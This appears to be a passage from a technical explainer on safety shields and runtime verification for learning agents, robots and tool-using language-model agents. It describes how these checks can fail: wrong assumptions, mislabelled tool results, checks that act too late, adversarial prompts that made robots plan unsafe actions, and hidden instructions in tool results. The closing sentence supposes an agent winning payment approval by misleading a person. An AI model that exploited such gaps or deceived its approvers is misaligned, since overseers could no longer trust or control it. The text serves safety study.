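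The convergence proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so they don't guarantee anything about a strategy learned from finite training. For the grids, Bozkurt and colleagues calculated the true worst-case probabilities with the model checker PRISM, which needs a full model that the agent did not use in learning. For the arm, they could only estimate success from test runs, and the opponent chose the position that was worst by the agent's own estimates. The opponent also has only the moves that the designer programmed, so the designer still has to decide what other agents can do. Real drivers can't be made to behave as badly as possible during training.

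### Building a shield

An agent that learns from rewards makes mistakes, which is unacceptable if a mistake is a crash. A shield prevents such mistakes by checking each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an earlier idea for protecting ordinary software to agents that are still learning. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank while trying to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

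The designer builds the shield in four steps:

1. Choose what the shield observes. Here it is the water level, and the shield ignores everything that affects only the energy bill.
2. Write an abstraction of how the observations can change. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The environment chooses the exact amounts.
3. Combine the abstraction with an automaton for the safety formula and compute the winning region of the resulting game, which has 602 states.
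4. In each state, block every action that could lead out of the winning region.

The shield does not let the agent open the valve if the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and the level has to stay below 100. It also blocks the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Between these levels, the agent may open or close the valve, subject to the three-second rule.

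A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose first and replace the action if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for a controller that can no longer learn. While the agent is still learning, the designer must decide which reward to record for the rejected action. An agent that receives the replacement's reward may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, and even one that receives a penalty may keep the unsafe action in its final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training in both cases.

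They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, like the maximally permissive rule in the car-following game.

### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee covers every agent, however badly it has learned, and every environment that fits the abstraction. It depends on these conditions:

- the real environment never does anything that the abstraction excludes;
- the sensors report the correct observations;
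- the system starts in the winning region;
- the shield stays switched on, and the machine carries out the actions it approves.

Alshiekh and colleagues count every state in which the environment has broken the first condition, by contradicting the abstraction, as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in environments that fit. Suppose someone installs a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres per second. The level is 93, the agent opens the valve, and one second later the level is 96. An operator would probably close the valve early and accept the wear, since two more seconds would bring the level to 102. But the game now counts as won, so the shield permits every action from then on.

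Their experiments tested shields under favourable conditions.

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to synthesise the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 grid | hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb | 2 seconds | no violations, faster learning |
| 15 by 9 grid | hitting walls or a moving robot | 0.6 seconds | no violations |
| simulated car | hitting walls | 2 seconds | no crashes |
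| Seaquest, a submarine game | running out of oxygen, surfacing needlessly | not reported | no violations, same score |
| water tank | overflow, running dry, rapid switching | under 1 second | best policy found sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The results show that a shield can protect a learning agent without harming its performance, but they don't test whether a designer can write a correct abstraction of a busy street. The car drove around a block with no other traffic, and the moving robot on the larger grid circled the centre on a course that the abstraction described precisely. In Seaquest, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the game's memory, while the agent received only the screen image.

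### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that allows only actions guaranteed to be safe is useless when the winning region is empty, as in the car-following game if the car ahead can reverse. In 2020 Nils Jansen and co-authors proposed probabilistic shields for such cases. The designer supplies an MDP and calculates each action's probability of leading to a violation within a given number of steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and the designer allows twice the minimum, the shield permits an action with a risk of 3% and blocks one with a risk of 5%. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves this calculation to run time.

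The limit applies to each decision separately, so small risks can accumulate, as they did with the warning lamp. The probabilities also come from the designer's model of the other agents, which brings back the difficulty with MDPs. A 2021 method updates the probabilities during operation, but *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) notes that it keeps the same transition graph. If a driver makes a move that isn't in the graph, the shield has no probability to update.

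### Shields that repair their assumptions

Georgescu and colleagues change the logical assumptions themselves. Their main example is a pump in a mine, with two guarantees and an assumption:

- G(high water implies X pump on);
- G(methane implies X pump off), because pumping could ignite the gas;
- assumption: G(not (high water and methane)).

If high water and methane occur together, the two guarantees contradict each other. A monitor detects the violation and pauses the agent. A learning program then weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened, and a GR(1) synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they aren't, the program uses the tool's counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees too. In the mine, the new rule is to pump when the water is high unless there is methane, and the tool synthesizes a new shield from this rule.

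The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, and were then tested in one where it failed. Success means satisfying the repaired guarantees, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed rule from the original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| fixed rule from the repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
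| agent with a fixed shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| agent with an adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| constrained policy optimisation | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

The last two methods have no shield and learn to respect the constraints during training. Both satisfied every constraint in the training environment but almost never did after a single assumption failed, which shows how completely such learning can depend on that environment.

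In a second test, once the submarine's oxygen in Seaquest fell to a certain level, the submarine used it up twice as fast as the shield assumed. The fixed shield failed, while the adaptive shield always kept the submarine supplied, partly by dropping the requirement to reach some of the divers. The adaptive shield scored about 59 points, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen model from the start. The two constrained-learning methods were also safe this time, but so cautious that they scored only about 20.

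A repaired specification is always realizable from the current state, but the repair may have had to drop an important requirement. Suppose our car is at speed 3 with a gap of 1 when the car ahead stops dead. No controller can prevent a crash, so any realizable repair has to drop "never crash". This problem does not arise in the mine example because the specification can be repaired before the pump does any damage. Pausing to compute the repair is also harmless in the mine, but it would not be on a motorway. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated learning and synthesis can become slow for large specifications.

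Making the assumptions explicit also lets operators check them. When the designers added the requirement that high water must always eventually clear, synthesis failed because methane might never disappear. They had to assume that the mine would always eventually be free of methane for two consecutive steps. An agent that has merely learned to pump between gas leaks contains no comparable statement for a mine operator to check. Even with this assumption, the shield only keeps the goal achievable and doesn't force the agent to pursue it.

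### Language models that plan for robots

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which turns an instruction such as "bring the box to the loading bay" into a list of actions. Researchers have checked such plans against temporal-logic rules since 2023, when Ziyi Yang and colleagues translated safety rules from English into LTL and removed actions that would violate them.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also protects the robot against harmful instructions from its user. A separate language model combines general safety rules with the robot's map to produce temporal-logic formulas for its current surroundings. A synthesis program then changes the proposed plan as little as necessary to satisfy them. In tests with prompts designed to make the robot misbehave, the proportion of unsafe plans that it carried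 out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

This approach models the user as part of an open system by treating their messages as hostile moves, but it takes the surroundings from the map, so it still models the building largely as a closed system. If someone steps into a doorway that the map shows as empty, the formulas and the plan are both out of date.

### Rules for tool calls

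Language models also act as software agents by sending tool calls, short texts that name a program to run and give its inputs. A shop's agent might have tools for checking a customer's identity and paying refunds. User messages, tool results and messages from other agents are environment moves, because the agent can't choose them.

A few words can determine whether a rule takes these moves into account. Under the rule "no refund before the agent has called the identity check", the agent can call the check, receive the answer "no match" and still pay. The rule "no refund before the identity check has returned a match" forbids this, but whether a refund ever becomes possible then depends on the environment, so the agent can no longer guarantee that the customer gets one.

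*AgentLTL* (2026) checks the recorded sequence of tool calls against temporal rules. In its introductory example, two agents give the same answer, one after searching the files and finding supporting evidence, the other without searching. A test of the final answer alone would pass both. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) also checks recorded calls. One of its two sources is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool results, so the environment is adversarial. But a recording can show only that an agent broke a rule, not what the agent would have done next if a shield had blocked the call.

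Two other systems intervene while the agent is running. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, which constrains the language model as it generates each tool call so that the call complies with the rules. Its formal model updates a record of the tools' state after every call, and rules can refer to that state, so tool results count as moves. However, text addressed to the user ends the session in the underlying model of an agent, so the user's reply is not a move in the same run.

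*MENTOR* (2026) uses LTL to specify the order of tool calls, restrictions that tool results impose, and actions the agent must complete before it finishes. Separate constraints limit the inputs to each call. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which call has to come first or how to correct the inputs. It can also act earlier by preventing the language model from generating the words of an unsafe call.

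Because the task and some tool results are in ordinary language, a second language model decides which propositions they make true. It serves the same function as the water tank's sensors, but it can misread text. Suppose it labels 99% of tool results correctly and its errors are independent. In a task with 20 tool results, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a label is wrong, the temporal logic still enforces the rule exactly, but it does so using a false description of what happened.

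Checking each call only when the agent makes it may also catch a problem too late. Suppose the agent must close every customer file it opens before it finishes, and closing a file requires a supervisor's approval. Opening a file breaks no rule, but the supervisor may never reply. A monitor that checks only for rules already broken would let the agent open the file, whereas a shield that computes the winning region would block it or require an assumption about the supervisor.

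### Guarantees from a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for advanced AI systems in general, with three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of establishing safety with certainty. For the water tank, these parts are the abstraction, the safety formula and the computation of the winning region. The surroundings of advanced AI systems are far harder to describe than those of the tank.

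Critics object that no adequate model of an open world exists. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbolic models, and that people lack the detailed models and data needed to extend strong guarantees to the physical world. For instance, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body that biologists cannot supply.

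Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof holds only relative to its world model, and they allow the model to express uncertainty. For a safety property, the model must include everything the environment might do, but it can include more and need not be accurate in every detail. The shield for the tank works without knowing the exact outflow. But each added possibility makes it harder to find a controller. For an open world, a model broad enough to be sound may include so many possibilities that no useful system can be proved safe.

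Another reply is to monitor the model during operation and switch to a safe fallback when an observation contradicts it. This works for the mine pump, but not for a car following so closely that it cannot avoid a crash the first time the car ahead stops suddenly. The system has to stay in states from which the fallback would still work if the environment departed from the model, and calculating those states requires a model of how large that departure can be.

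Supporters can also point out that testing relies on a world model, since a tester assumes that future situations will resemble the tests. An explicit model at least lets others examine that assumption, which is a good reason to write the model down, though doing so doesn't make it correct.

The most convincing reply is to begin with restricted tasks. A mine pump or a warehouse robot has few ways to affect its surroundings, and engineers can measure most of them. For a software agent, the designer can list the available tools and state what each one may change. But if the agent also writes to people, their responses are environment moves. A shield can enforce a rule that requires approval before every payment, but the agent might get that approval by misleading the person who gives it.
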